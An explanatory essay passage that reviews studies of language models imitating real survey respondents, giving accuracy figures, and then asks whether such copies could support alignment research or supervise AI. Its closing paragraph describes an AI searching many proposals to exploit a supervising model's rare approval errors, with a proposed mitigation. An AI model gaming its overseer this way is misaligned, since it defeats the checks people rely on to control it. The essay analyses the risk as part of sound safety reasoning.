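Several teams have used language models to imitate real people, mostly for survey research. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, who each spent about two and a half hours on more than 500 questions. The team gave a language model some of each person's answers and asked it to predict others. It scored 72%, which is 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions again. But the questions came from well-known experiments that the model might have seen in training.

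Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on topics including privacy, politics and hiring algorithms. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. The team scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's real answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for instance, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833.

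Models given a person's full set of earlier answers scored 0.748 on average. Models given only 14 facts, such as age, education and political party, scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse. Models given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers helped the models tell people apart only slightly better. The correlation between predicted and real answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the 14 facts. Peng and colleagues also found that the models relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than the people they were imitating.

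*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results in a version updated with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026. In the study, 1,052 American adults each gave a two-hour interview to an AI and answered surveys. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped too closely with the information given to the model. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances.

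| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

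The interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and people's consistency in their own answers. This result is much more encouraging than the earlier study's, although the two studies used different questions, models and measures. Removing a random 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A rough picture of a person is therefore enough to answer many of these questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model has captured the finer details of how the person thinks.

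The models did much worse at predicting choices that affected how much real money people received. In five economic games, people made decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. Claude's predictions from the interview and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the answers didn't help. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when incentives change. This is a serious limitation if a copy is to be trusted with power.

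### From survey answers to years of research

A survey offers a few possible answers to one question at a time, but a researcher has to choose the question, invent the possible answers and notice months later that an early choice was wrong. The tests above don't measure these abilities. Alignment research would also require such models to work on genuinely new concepts and future interventions, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which re-examined the Twin-2K-500 data, warns that its test doesn't show whether they would.

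These studies also reveal little about the method in the 2025 essay. They used no brain data and relied on large existing language models, which the essay warns against. Such a model, trained to imitate a mathematician, might write excellent mathematics in that person's style, but much of the ability would come from the original model. A project that relied on that ability would be trusting the original model and would have to align it directly.

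A better test would be to give a model everything a researcher had written and read up to a certain date, then have it predict her next three years of work, including which projects she abandoned and which mistakes she caught. The developers could also show the model and the researcher new arguments with hidden flaws and compare their reactions. A good result would cover only ordinary research, but it would be far better evidence than a survey.

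Supervising an AI is closer to what the existing tests measure, because the model only has to predict one judgement at a time. But the AI may search for the model's mistakes, a problem Yudkowsky raised with Christiano. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the proposals the real person would reject. If the AI can consider a million such proposals, about 100 of them will pass. The project could reduce this danger by using the model only to reject proposals and having the real person examine the rest. The person would have far less to read, but would still have to spot the flaws the model missed.
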